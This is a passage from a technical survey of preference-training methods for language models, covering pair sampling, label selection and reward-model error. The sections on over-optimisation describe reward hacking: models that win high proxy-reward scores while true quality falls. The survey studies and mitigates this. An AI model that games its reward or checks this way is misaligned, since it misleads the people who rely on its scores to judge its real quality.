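InfoNCA beats DPO on all three measures, but it also trains on more answers per prompt. In an ablation with only two answers per prompt, InfoNCA scored 7.38 on MT-Bench and 90.7% on AlpacaEval, practically the same as DPO. The soft labels themselves seem to have added very little, and the gain came with the third and fourth answers. Human judges liked DPO about as much as InfoNCA when DPO was trained on pairs of the best answer and each of the others.

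### Fitting absolute values

NCA, the other method in the same paper, tries to stop chosen outputs from becoming less likely. It considers one output at a time, which comes from π* or π_ref with equal chance. The probability that it came from π* is

π*(y|x) / ( π*(y|x) + π_ref(y|x) ) = σ( r(x,y)/β − log Z(x) )

The model predicts this probability as σ(h), so the best h is r/β − log Z(x), with no free constant. In practice the loss for K outputs is

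−Σ_i [ s_i log σ(h_i) + (1/K) log σ(−h_i) ]

The first term raises an output's implicit reward and the second lowers it. They balance at h_i = log(K s_i), which is never negative for the best output in the group.

NCA still can't distinguish two bad outputs from two good ones, because the labels s_i don't change if every reward in the group rises or falls by the same amount. With b = β = 1, its target implicit rewards are −0.62 and 0.38 for A and B, and the same for C and D. The correct values are −1.23 and −0.23 for the first pair, and 0.77 and 1.77 for the second. NCA would therefore make B more likely, although π* makes it less likely. NCA sets the level of each group as if the group were typical of the reference model's outputs, which is a poor assumption for a pair of refusals or wrong answers.

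With hard labels and K = 2, the target for every chosen output is h = log 2. At b = 0.1, an output reaches this target when it is 2^10, or about 1,000, times as likely as under the reference model. NCA therefore strongly pushes the model to imitate the chosen outputs, which helps if they are correct solutions. Chen and colleagues trained two Mistral models on UltraInteract, a dataset of paired solutions to reasoning problems. The table shows average scores on eight reasoning, programming and mathematics benchmarks.

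| Model | Before | DPO | NCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 24.5 | 25.5 | 35.7 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 56.3 | 50.1 | 57.9 |

On the larger model, DPO lowered the score on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, from 61.0 to 47.6, while NCA raised it to 62.8. The likelihood of chosen outputs fell under DPO and rose under NCA, which Chen and colleagues suggest explains the scores.

NCA's 11-point gain on the smaller model may instead have come from training it on UltraInteract's chosen solutions for the first time. The researchers had already fine-tuned the larger model on those solutions, and NCA improved it by only 1.6 points. Fine-tuning the smaller model on them in the ordinary way would show how much of its gain depended on the rejected outputs.

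## Does it matter which pairs are compared?

Liu, Zhao and colleagues defend RSO by claiming that a maximum-likelihood estimate of π* requires preference pairs drawn from π* itself. If this were right, DPO would estimate the wrong model on most datasets, because the outputs in those datasets come from the reference model or from other models.

The claim is false as stated. Let μ(a,b|x) be the probability that a data-collection procedure puts outputs a and b in a pair. The probability of getting that pair with a as the chosen output is

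μ(a,b|x) × σ( r(x,a) − r(x,b) )

The logarithm turns this product into a sum. The log μ term depends on neither the reward nor the model in training, so it adds a constant to the log-likelihood and does not move the maximum. In the four-output example, C and D appear together in 1.5% of draws from the reference model and 18.9% of draws from π* at β = 1, but people choose D over C 73% of the time in both cases.

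The argument assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model with a reward the network can represent, that comparisons link all the outputs, and that labels are unlimited. If the network can't represent the reward exactly, it has to make errors, and training keeps them smallest on the most frequent pairs. This is the best defence of RSO's claim, since pairs from π* make the fit most accurate on the outputs a well-trained model will write.

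Gaps in coverage do more damage. If an output never appears in a pair, how good it is has no effect on how a DPO update changes its probability. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) includes a theorem that goes further, stating that the update leaves the probability of an absent high-reward output unchanged. That can't be literally true of a softmax, because the probabilities must sum to one. If training compares only A and B, and one update raises B's score by 1 and lowers A's by 1, D falls from 5% to 4.2%. In a real network the scores of absent outputs move too, as the work on likelihood displacement found.

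### Preferences that no reward explains

In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove that DPO's optimum is the same for every sampler if and only if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. They assume that both outputs in a pair are drawn independently from the same distribution μ, which gives every output nonzero probability. (This is a different team from those behind MC-PO and InfoNCA.)

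The argument above proves one half of the claim. The other half assumes that a single model is optimal for every μ. If μ puts almost all its probability on two outputs, that model must predict the preference between them almost perfectly. The same is true of any two outputs, so the model predicts every preference correctly, and the preferences must be Bradley–Terry.

When preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, the earlier result about Borda scores extends to any sampler. DPO's implicit reward ranks outputs by how often they beat outputs drawn from the sampler. In the earlier example, 60% of annotators rank three outputs A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. B came first there because all pairs were equally common. With other samplers, A comes first if C makes up less than 20% of the sampled outputs, and B comes first if C makes up more. Collecting more labels would not remove this difference,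 because it comes from how often each output is sampled for comparison.

The dependence is easiest to see in identity preference optimization (IPO), which Azar and colleagues introduced in 2024 to avoid relying on the Bradley–Terry model. For each pair it minimises

[ log( π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen) ) − log( π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected) ) − 1/(2β) ]²

Converted to this report's β, the optimum that Chen and colleagues give is

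π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × exp( w(y)/β ), where w(y) is the average probability that y beats an output from μ

This is a reward-weighted distribution with the average win rate in place of the reward. The win rate depends on the opponents, so IPO's optimum changes with the sampler even when preferences exactly follow the Bradley–Terry model. The table shows this for the four outputs at β = 0.1.

| Source of both outputs | Win rate of C | Win rate of D | Odds of D against C under IPO |
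|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.748 | 0.875 | 1.2 to 1 |
| All four equally often | 0.595 | 0.766 | 1.8 to 1 |
| π* at β = 1 | 0.543 | 0.731 | 2.2 to 1 |

D always has the higher win rate. Chen and colleagues prove that IPO keeps the right order under any sampler if preferences are "strongly transitive", meaning that the preference between two outputs is at least as strong as the preference between either of them and any output ranked between them. Bradley–Terry preferences have this property. They also prove that, under some conditions, sampling good outputs more often widens the gaps between them, as the table shows. Without strong transitivity, the sampler can change the order drastically. For any number of outputs above two, they construct preferences with a clear best output that can land in any position except last, depending on the sampler.

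### When a model's outputs feed the next round

Suppose people prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each 80% of the time. No ranking fits these preferences. If the sampler produces all three equally often, each wins half its comparisons, and IPO leaves a uniform reference model unchanged. If the sampler produces X 60% of the time and the others 20% each, Z does best, because it usually beats X, the output it is compared with most often.

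Now let each round's trained model supply the pairs for the next round, with the uniform reference model fixed and β = 0.1.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial sampler | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| After round 1 | 22% | 7% | 72% |
| After round 2 | 2% | 72% | 25% |
| After round 3 | 66% | 32% | 2% |

The model keeps moving to whichever output beats its current favourite. Chen and colleagues analyse such loops with two settings. A fraction λ of the sampled outputs comes from the current model and the rest from a fixed source. The reference for each round is proportional to π_t^α × π_ref^(1−α), where π_t is the current model, so α = 0 keeps the original reference and α = 1 replaces it every round. For a cycle in which each output wins with probability 1/2 + a, the balanced mixture is unstable if

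α² + a²λ²/(3β²) > 1

In the example, with α = 0 and λ = 1, this happens when β is below about 0.17. A separate theorem guarantees convergence from any starting point, for any preferences, if β is large enough, which in this example means above about 0.26. Replacing the reference every round makes the balanced mixture unstable at every temperature if some of the outputs come from the current model.

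With transitive preferences, the problem is instead that the model can concentrate on the top output. IPO eventually puts all its probability there when α = 1. When α is below 1, it stops short of that but comes closer as λ/(β(1−α)) grows. Chen and colleagues report similar behaviour for DPO. Their invariance result shows that in the Bradley–Terry case the sampler has no effect on DPO's optimum, so only the changing reference can concentrate the model. The rounds converge to π* at a temperature of β(1−α). With α = 0.9 and β = 1, that temperature is 0.1, and D has more than 99.9% of the probability. A developer who wants to refresh the reference can therefore compensate by raising β.

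Their experiments use HelpSteer, a dataset in which people scored multiple responses to each prompt on several qualities. For each pair among four responses, the researchers picked one quality at random and converted the difference in scores into a preference probability. They kept 118 sets of preferences with cycles and 4,924 that were strongly transitive, then applied the update formula 3,000 times to each. Oscillation increased with α and λ/β in the cyclic sets, and the final model's entropy fell towards zero in the transitive ones.

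These runs confirm the formulas on realistic numbers, but they involve no language model and no finite sample of labels. Cycles appeared in only about 2% of the sets, even though picking a new quality for each pair makes them more likely. For most prompts, loss of variety seems a more realistic concern than endless cycling.

### Which pairs are worth a label

With a limited number of labels, the choice of pairs matters even if every preference follows the Bradley–Terry model, because it determines how precisely the reward can be estimated. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) proposes generating many outputs per prompt and labelling only the most useful pairs, because generating an output is cheap and getting a person to compare two is expensive.

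Their measure of success is the shortfall, the KL-penalised objective's value at π* minus its value at the trained model. For DPO with n labels, they prove that with high probability the shortfall is at most a constant times

tr( I Σ⁺ ) / n

The matrix Σ is the average of g gᵀ over the chosen pairs, where g is the gradient of a pair's difference in implicit reward with respect to the model's parameters. It describes what can be learned from those pairs. Σ⁺ is its inverse, restricted to the directions that comparisons can reveal. I is the Fisher information matrix of π*, which describes how much a small change in each parameter changes the model's output probabilities. The trace, tr, is the sum of the diagonal entries. If the model has one separate score per output, the whole expression is proportional to the average squared error in the estimated reward gap between two outputs drawn from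 π*. Errors about outputs that π* rarely produces therefore add little to this average.

Han and colleagues also prove a lower bound for any method of learning from the labels, with the same trace averaged over possible true parameters. The two bounds differ by constants that could be large, but both imply that a good set of pairs should minimise this trace.

The four-output example is small enough that we can calculate the shortfall directly with the standard large-sample formula. At β = 1, π* scores 1.23 on the objective. The table shows how many labels it takes to reduce the average shortfall to 0.01.

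| Pairs that people compare | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| Two different outputs from the reference model | 990 |
| Two different outputs from π* | 410 |
| All six pairs equally often | 410 |
| Only neighbours in the ranking (A–B, B–C, C–D) | 430 |
| Only A with D | No number is enough |

Sampling pairs from π* takes less than half as many labels as sampling them from the reference model, which gives some statistical support to RSO's use of π*. But comparing all pairs equally often works just as well. The reference model does badly here because it rarely produces D, which matters a lot under π*. For real text, sampling all outputs equally often would yield only gibberish, and sampling from something close to π* is one practical way to get enough good outputs into the comparisons.

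The matrix Σ doesn't account for how predictable a label is, which affects the label's value. In *PILAF* (2025), Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues derive a similar formula that applies to any sampler and also weights each pair by p(1−p), where p is the probability that a person prefers one output to the other. This factor is 0.25 for a tie, 0.20 for a reward gap of 1, and 0.045 for a gap of 3. A developer learns most from a label when the answer is hard to predict and the two outputs have very different gradients. Leaving out the factor does little harm in Han and colleagues' setting, because they choose pairs before anyone has labelled anything, when the developer doesn't know the gaps.

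For the same reason, the developer doesn't know π*, so Han and colleagues calculate both matrices from the reference model instead. They prove that this is nearly as good when the reference model's parameters are close to those of π*.

In simulations with a very uneven reference model and small reward differences, pairs selected this way gave almost the same shortfall as pairs selected with knowledge of π*. Uniformly chosen pairs did worse, and pairs drawn from the reference model, the usual practice, did worst and hardly improved with more labels. In a second simulation, with 200 prompts and 16 candidate outputs per prompt, the method reduced the shortfall by 4% to 44% compared with Dope, an earlier design method, and by 58% to 61% compared with a one-batch version of ActiveDPO.

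The researchers then trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews from only 175 comparisons. Their selection method gave a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence, whether it chose which of 1,000 prompts to label or which two of eight outputs to compare. They also trained 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia models on 50% or 60% of the 160,800 pairs in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset. GPT-4.1 compared each model's answers with the dataset's chosen answers, and the model trained on pairs selected by the researchers' method had the higher win rate at all three sampling temperatures.

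The dataset test is less relevant to which outputs to compare, because the pairs already existed and the method could only select which ones to keep. The baseline was an arbitrary subset. The eight-output test on film reviews is closer to the intended use, but it is very small.

### Sampling around the current model

Feng and colleagues consider a later stage, when a partly trained model π is about to generate new pairs for people to label. Their method, PILAF, uses two variations on that model:

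π⁺ ∝ π × (π/π_ref)^β and π⁻ ∝ π × (π_ref/π)^β

π⁺ exaggerates what training has changed so far, and π⁻ partly undoes it. Half of the time, both outputs come from π. The other half, one comes from π⁺ and one from π⁻.

The reason for this design lies in the gradient of the DPO loss. Let z be the model's implicit reward gap for a pair, and Δ the true gap. The pair's contribution to the DPO update is proportional to σ(Δ) − σ(z), whereas the gradient of the KL-penalised objective contains Δ − z. When the two gaps are close,

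σ(Δ) − σ(z) ≈ (Δ − z) / (2 + e^z + e^(−z))

DPO thus gives too little weight to pairs that the model scores far apart. The mixture of π⁺ and π⁻ generates those pairs more often. With the theoretically correct mixing proportion, a pair's frequency is multiplied by a factor proportional to 2 + e^z + e^(−z), which cancels the denominator. The DPO update then points in the direction that raises the objective fastest, up to a second-order error.

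Feng and colleagues prove that the direction is right and that the shortfall is typically at most proportional to the number of parameters divided by n. They call the sampler optimal, but they don't prove that every other sampler does worse. In the four-output example, the idealised sampler would need about 470 labels once the model has reached π*, slightly more than the 410 for pairs drawn directly from π*. Its advantage should therefore come while the model is still some distance from π*.

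The practical version applies the formulas one token at a time and fixes the mixing proportion at one half, on the grounds that the normalising constants of π⁺ and π⁻ are close to 1 when β is small. But the final model's average implicit reward in the experiments was about 2.5, so the constant for π⁺ must average at least e^2.5, or about 12. The correct proportion depends on the product of the two constants, which can still be near 1 if the implicit reward varies little between outputs to the same prompt.

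The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B at β = 0.1, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model in place of human annotators. In the iterative setting, the model generates one large batch of pairs and then trains on it. In the online setting, it generates new pairs at every step. "Best and worst of eight" means that the researchers used the model's own implicit reward to pick two of eight outputs for labelling. "Current and reference" means that one output comes from the current model and the other from the reference model. This method also changes the loss.

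| Setting | Sampler | Reward | KL divergence | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative | Current model | −10.16 | 35.2 | −13.68 |
| Iterative | Best and worst of eight | −10.13 | 32.4 | −13.37 |
| Iterative | Current and reference | −10.51 | 22.9 | −12.80 |
| Iterative | PILAF | −9.80 | 25.0 | −12.30 |
| Online | Current model | −4.96 | 21.5 | −7.11 |
| Online | Best and worst of eight | −5.54 | 12.4 | −6.77 |
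| Online | Current and reference | −6.42 | 16.5 | −8.07 |
| Online | PILAF | −4.88 | 15.4 | −6.42 |

(For the current-and-reference sampler in the online setting, Feng and colleagues print an objective of −8.96, but their own reward and divergence give −8.07.)

PILAF reached the best objective value in both settings, and in the iterative one it matched the other methods' final rewards after about 40% less training. Generating its pairs takes about 1.5 times as much compute as ordinary sampling. PILAF also did better than ordinary sampling when training started from a model that had overfitted to an old dataset.

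However, the test conditions favoured the theory. The same reward model generated labels using the Bradley–Terry formula and scored the results, so the experiments can't show how well PILAF performs with inconsistent annotators. PILAF also offers no benefit in the first round, when the current model equals the reference and both variations reduce to it. Han and colleagues' method is for that round.

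### Choosing from a pool of scored outputs

Many developers have a reward model that can score every output, so labeling pairs takes almost no effort. The most common rule is to generate several outputs per prompt, choose the one with the highest score and reject the one with the lowest. *PLaMo-100B* (2024), a report on a 100-billion-parameter Japanese model, describes this rule with eight outputs per prompt.

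Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, tested whether the rule improves with a larger pool. (They are not the team that proposed preference matching.) They trained four Llama and Mistral models with DPO on pairs from pools of 5 to 200 outputs, scored by the reward model ArmoRM. Results on AlpacaEval 2 fluctuated or got worse as the pool grew.

To find out why, they took 200 outputs per prompt and marked seven points in the reward distribution: the lowest reward, the highest, the mean, and the points one and two standard deviations on either side of the mean. They built a dataset for each of the 21 possible pairs and trained each of the four models on every dataset. The best pair was usually the outputs two standard deviations above and below the mean. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this pair gave a length-adjusted win rate of 48.2%, about three points more than pairing the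 highest reward with the lowest. Pairing two good outputs, at one and two standard deviations above the mean, gave only 34.6%. None of the 84 trained models was worse than its starting point.

Pairing the highest-scoring output with the lowest-scoring one produced the lowest training loss, which Xiao and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting. Another possibility is that the worst of 200 outputs is often obviously broken, so a model gains little from learning to avoid it. MC-PO's test with damaged copies of chosen outputs gives some support to this second explanation.

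The poor result for two good outputs is compatible with the statistical theory, in which near-ties are the most informative, because the theory assumes that labels are random. With random labels, a near-tie goes each way about half the time, which reveals how small the gap is. A reward model that always puts the higher score first labels a given near-tie the same way every time, even when that label is wrong.

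For practical use, the researchers recommend rejecting the lowest of five random outputs and choosing the highest of the whole pool. With this rule, results mostly improved as the pool grew. They describe the lowest of five as a stand-in for two standard deviations below the mean, but for normally distributed rewards it averages only 1.2 below. This suggests that the exact position matters less than avoiding extreme outliers. The gain is also modest for the extra sampling. With 400 outputs per prompt, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a length-adjusted win rate of 49.1%, compared with 48.2% in an earlier team's DPO run with five.

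This explains how the highest-versus-lowest rule can still work. With four outputs, the two picks are on average about one standard deviation above and below the mean. That distance grows to 1.4 with eight outputs and 2.7 with 200. Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4*, use the rule with only four outputs, so the picks stay well away from the range where it fails. On most prompts, they also keep a pair only if the chosen answer scores above 6 out of 10 and leads the rejected one by at least two points. They do not compare the rule with any alternative, so the quality of their models is not evidence for it.

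Another approach keeps an existing set of pairs and changes how much each one counts. *WPO* (Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) multiplies each pair's DPO loss by a weight for each of its outputs. The weight is based on the average probability per token under the current model, adjusted for how confident the model is at each step. Pairs that the model could have written count more, which is meant to imitate drawing new pairs from it. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with standard deviations over five runs. The mixed data combine outputs from the starting model and GPT-4 Turbo.

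| Starting model | Source of outputs | DPO | WPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Other models | 20.6 ± 0.7% | 24.4 ± 1.4% |
| Mistral 7B | Mixed | 37.9 ± 1.2% | 42.0 ± 1.7% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Other models | 28.2 ± 0.5% | 33.8 ± 1.3% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Mixed | 44.2 ± 1.2% | 45.8 ± 1.3% |

With unlimited labels, full coverage and a correct model, reweighting the pairs would change nothing, so these gains indicate how far real training is from those conditions. However, on one benchmark, the mathematics problems in GSM8K, the Llama model trained on mixed data fell from 75.8% to 66.7% with WPO, but only to 75.1% with DPO.

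Weighting pairs only by the probability of the rejected output worked about as well as full WPO, while weighting only by the chosen output was usually worse than plain DPO. Zhou and colleagues conclude that rejected outputs should come from the current model. One more specific explanation is the squeezing effect, in which lowering the probability of an already unlikely output also takes probability away from many other outputs. WPO gives little weight to pairs whose rejected output is unlikely.

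Pan and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that the quality of the chosen outputs matters most and the quality of the rejected ones matters little. In their experiments, raising the quality of the chosen outputs improved DPO whether they held the rejected outputs fixed or kept the quality gap constant. Changing only the rejected outputs made little difference. Their theoretical argument uses the formula for pairs whose two outputs come from separate sources. In that formula, the trained model depends on the ratio of the chosen source to the rejected one. They argue that changing the rejected source where chosen outputs are rare has little effect on the ratio where it matters.

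That formula requires the two outputs to be independent, which they aren't when a judge compares them. If people compared all pairs of the four outputs equally often, treating the winners and losers as independent would give a reward gap of about 1.25 between C and D, instead of the true gap of 1.

The experiments are easier to reconcile than the conclusions, because each varied something different.

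| Study | What varied | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Quality of chosen and rejected outputs | Better chosen outputs |
| Xiao and colleagues | Reward of both outputs, all from the starting model | A high chosen reward and a low but not extreme rejected one |
| Zhou and colleagues | Weight of each pair, by its probability under the current model | Rejected outputs that the model is likely to write |

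Xiao and colleagues also found that improving the chosen output helped, provided the rejected one was clearly worse. In their study, the rejected output made a large difference mainly when its quality was close to that of the chosen one, and Pan and colleagues' argument would not apply in that case. Zhou and colleagues changed the likelihood of the rejected outputs rather than their quality, and a poor output can still be typical of the model.

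RSO's results are harder to reconcile with those of Xiao and colleagues. RSO paired outputs that had both been selected for high reward, and these pairs worked better than ordinary ones, whereas Xiao and colleagues found that pairing two good outputs was one of the weaker choices. RSO drew four pairs per prompt from a random selection, so the gap within each pair varied, while Xiao and colleagues used one pair with a fixed gap. The models, tasks and reward models also differed. Nobody has tested both kinds of pair on the same model, so it is unclear which difference explains the conflicting results.

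## What happens when the reward model is wrong?

The methods described above treat the reward as correct, but trained reward models make many errors, and exponential weighting enlarges them. If a reward model overrates one output by δ, the odds of sampling that output rather than any other given output rise by a factor of exp(δ/β). For an error of one point, the factor is about 7 at β = 0.5 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

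In the four-output example, suppose the reward model gives B a reward of 3.5 instead of 1 and scores the other outputs correctly.

| β | Probability of B | Average score | Average true reward | True reward if all scores were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 0.30 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 2.63 | 1.12 | 1.22 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 3.19 | 1.21 | 1.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 3.43 | 1.13 | 2.55 |
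| 0.1 | 0.999 | 3.50 | 1.00 | 3.00 |

As β falls, the average score keeps rising, but the average true reward peaks near β = 1 and then drops towards 1, B's true reward. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* notes that sharp weighting also magnifies small errors in how a reward model combines the views of annotators who disagree.

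Even if a reward model's errors average zero over all outputs, the highest-scored outputs tend to be overrated. An output can get a top score because it is very good, because a large error raised its score, or both, so selecting for high scores also selects for errors that raise them. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

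### Independent normal errors

Write the score as r = v + e, where v is the true reward and e is the error. Suppose that under the reference model v and e are independent and normal, with mean zero and variances s² and t². The weight exp(r/β) is then exp(v/β) times exp(e/β), so it acts on each part separately. For the true reward,

exp( −v²/(2s²) ) × exp( v/β ) = constant × exp( −(v − s²/β)²/(2s²) )

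This is a normal curve with the same width, centred on s²/β. By the same argument, the average error moves to t²/β. A share s²/(s² + t²) of the apparent gain is therefore real at every temperature. With s = t = 1 and β = 0.5, the average score rises by 4 and the true reward by 2. With the same s and t, the winner of best-of-64 scores about 3.3 on average, and half of that is also error.

A developer can easily correct errors of this kind by raising β. The best estimate of an output's true reward is its score multiplied by s²/(s² + t²), and multiplying every score by that factor is equivalent to dividing β by it. When half the variance in scores is error, the correction is to double β.

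In this case the true reward never falls, however small β is. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) derives the matching result for selection by score. The true reward did fall in the paper's experiments, so it concludes that real reward model errors must violate these assumptions.

The size of the reward model's error may depend on the quality of the output. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives an example in which the true reward, v, is standard normal. The reward model makes normal errors with variance 4 on ordinary outputs, those with v between −1 and 1, and scores all others perfectly. Its errors average zero at every level of quality. If a developer keeps only outputs that score above a threshold, their average true reward climbs to about 0.74 as the threshold rises, falls to about 0.31, and then slowly climbs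 towards 1. It falls because very high scores come much more often from large errors on ordinary outputs than from excellent outputs. (The paper gives the final limit as 0, but it is 1, because the better ordinary outputs need smaller errors to pass.) If the errors were normal and independent of v, the average true reward would grow without limit.

### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above t shrinks more slowly than exp(−at) for every positive a. If the scores are heavy-tailed, Z(x), the average of exp(r/β), is infinite at every temperature, so π* does not exist and the KL-penalised objective has no maximum.

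Kwa and colleagues prove that a model can then have an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model. They do this by moving a small amount of probability to extremely high-scoring outputs. Suppose the reference model's scores exceed x with probability 1/x³ when x is large. A model that scores above 1,000 once in a thousand attempts, and otherwise behaves like the reference model, raises the average score by at least 1 at a divergence of about 0.013. Scoring above a million once in 100,000 attempts raises the average by at least 10 at a divergence of only about 0.0003.

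If the true reward is not heavy-tailed, such a small divergence can hardly change its average, so the model can have an enormous score and still be no better than the reference model. This result holds only if the scores have a finite average under the reference model, but the errors need not be independent of quality. It shows only that such models exist. Kwa and colleagues think training on the penalised objective would more likely increase both the score and the divergence, and the true reward might then rise as well.

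They also prove a more hopeful result. If the error and the true reward are independent, neither is heavy-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the true reward under π* grows without limit as β approaches zero. The proof assumes that π* exists at every temperature, which requires slightly more than the theorem's conditions. For example, if the error exceeds t with probability exp(−t), its tail is not heavy by the definition above, but Z(x) is infinite for any β of 1 or less, so π* does not exist at those temperatures.

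*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) similarly finds that the tail of the error distribution determines whether optimising too hard is useless or harmful.

Real outputs have a maximum length, so there are finitely many of them and Z(x) is always finite, but a few rare outputs could still have scores high enough to dominate it. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and found that the scores of 16,000 outputs from Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normal. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Producing the best one 1% of the time would raise the average score by less than 0.03 at a divergence of 13, which is a very small gain for that much divergence. A stronger search might find worse cases, but heavy tails don't seem to explain the over-optimisation that researchers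 have measured so far.

### Measurements with a stand-in for people

Measuring over-optimisation with human judges is expensive, so most experiments use a large "gold" reward model instead. The gold model labels pairs, and researchers train a smaller proxy reward model on those labels. They then optimise against the proxy and check the gold score.

In 2022, Gao and colleagues introduced the setup that later studies followed, using a gold model of 6 billion parameters. For best-of-N, they found that the gain in gold score follows d(a − bd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b. They chose the formula using results for N up to 1,000, and it also predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

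More recent work asks how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), the true rewards are independent normal draws with standard deviation s, and the gain over the reference model is at most

s √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible outputs that are relevant to a given prompt. With p = 0.001 and 300,000 comparisons, the limit stops rising at a divergence of about 6.4. Best-of-N reaches that divergence at N ≈ 1,600, and π* reaches it when β is about 0.28 times the standard deviation of the scores, if the scores are normally distributed. Doubling the attainable gain requires quadrupling the logarithm. When p is near 1, that means increasing the number of comparisons from a thousand to about eight trillion.

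Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using 600 outputs for each of 1,000 prompts. The law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance. Its curve levels off at high divergence rather than falling, so it describes what good use of the data can achieve. A badly chosen N or β can still do worse.

Khalaf and colleagues studied best-of-N and soft best-of-N with small Pythia models and 12,600 outputs for each of 800 prompts. They trained the proxy reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 pairs, sometimes with a quarter of the labels wrong. When best-of-N over-optimised, soft best-of-N with a well-chosen temperature reached the same peak in true reward without the later decline. When a proxy conflicted with the gold model throughout, the best choice was to ignore the proxy. In a simpler test with one prompt, they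 reversed the proxy's ranking for the top 5% of outputs. From about N = 50, the best temperature gave a true reward about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-N.

They also present a theorem that the true reward has at most one turning point as N grows. As printed, the theorem covers any bounded true reward, but it doesn't hold for all of them. Suppose an output at score percentile u, between 0 and 1, has true reward 1 + u − 2u³⁰ + 3u¹⁰⁰⁰. The average true reward under best-of-N then rises from 1.44 at N = 1 to 1.56 at N = 5, falls to 1.06 at N = 30 and rises again to 1.56 at N = 1,000. A developer who finds a peak therefore may not have found the best N.

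A gold model is unnecessary when a problem's answer can be checked. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and an open reward model to choose among up to 512 answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at N = 512. On BigBench-Hard, which contains varied reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. The reward model was evidently choosing wrong answers on those tasks, and it had more of them to choose from as N grew.

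Results from reward-labelled preference training also get worse with larger pools, but overrated outputs may not be the main reason. When Xiao and colleagues paired the highest-scored output with the lowest, length-adjusted win rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct were 45.2%, 46.9%, 43.0% and 42.0% with pools of 5, 20, 60 and 400 outputs. Keeping the same chosen outputs from the pool of 400 but using less extreme rejected ones raised the win rate from 42.0% to 49.1%. Errors at the top of the ranking may still matter when both outputs are good. Pairing the highest-scored output with one two standard deviations above the mean, a gap of about one standard deviation, gave only 28.4%, even lower than pairing outputs one and two standard deviations above the mean.

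### Two kinds of reward hacking from limited labels

A reward can also be wrong because the labels are misleading by chance. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) distinguishes two ways this can harm a model trained on a fixed set of preference pairs.

In Type I reward hacking, a poor output looks good by chance. Suppose people compare A with B a thousand times but A with C only once, and C is one point worse than A. C wins 27% of the time. When it does, no other label contradicts the result, so the DPO loss keeps falling as the implicit reward of C rises above that of A. In Type II, a good output looks bad by chance. If the reference model already gave that output a high probability, training makes the model worse than it was at the start.

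Rashidinejad and Tian construct cases with three outputs and true rewards between 0 and 1 in which DPO, IPO and SimPO all fail. The trained model has at least a 10% chance of falling short of the best available model by more than 0.15 in the Type I case and more than 0.1 in the Type II case. Keeping the trained model close to the reference model does not prevent either failure, because the reference model does not reflect how many labels support each comparison.

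Their remedy for Type I is called POWER. It looks for the model that does best under the least favourable reward still consistent with the labels. It also replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for weighted entropy, −Σ w(y) π(y) log π(y), where the weight w(y) is one divided by the output's length |y|. After some algebra, the loss for a pair with chosen output c and rejected output d becomes

−log σ( b [ log π(c)/|c| − log π(d)/|d| + 1/|c| − 1/|d| ] ) − ηb log π(c)/|c|

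The last term is ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen outputs, with strength η. It helps because it favors a good output that was chosen in many comparisons over a bad one that was chosen once by luck. In the Type I case, POWER finds the best model if η is large enough, and the required η shrinks as the number of labels grows. More generally, Rashidinejad and Tian prove that POWER's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of labels, when it is compared with any model whose outputs the data cover well. The constant in this result grows exponentially with the range of the rewards.

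POWER still fails in the Type II case, so POWER-DL adds dynamic labels. Each label starts at 1 and moves gradually towards the value at which the pair would no longer change the model. For a pair with only one label, that value is the model's own predicted preference probability. If the pair is rare, the label reaches that value before the model has changed much, so the model stays close to its original prediction. If the pair is common, the model learns the preference before the label reaches that value.

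The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models. "DPO + SFT" adds a fine-tuning term to DPO.

| Starting model | Training pairs | DPO | DPO + SFT | SimPO | POWER | POWER-DL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | HelpSteer2 | 18.5% | 18.3% | 25.4% | 29.6% | 31.5% |
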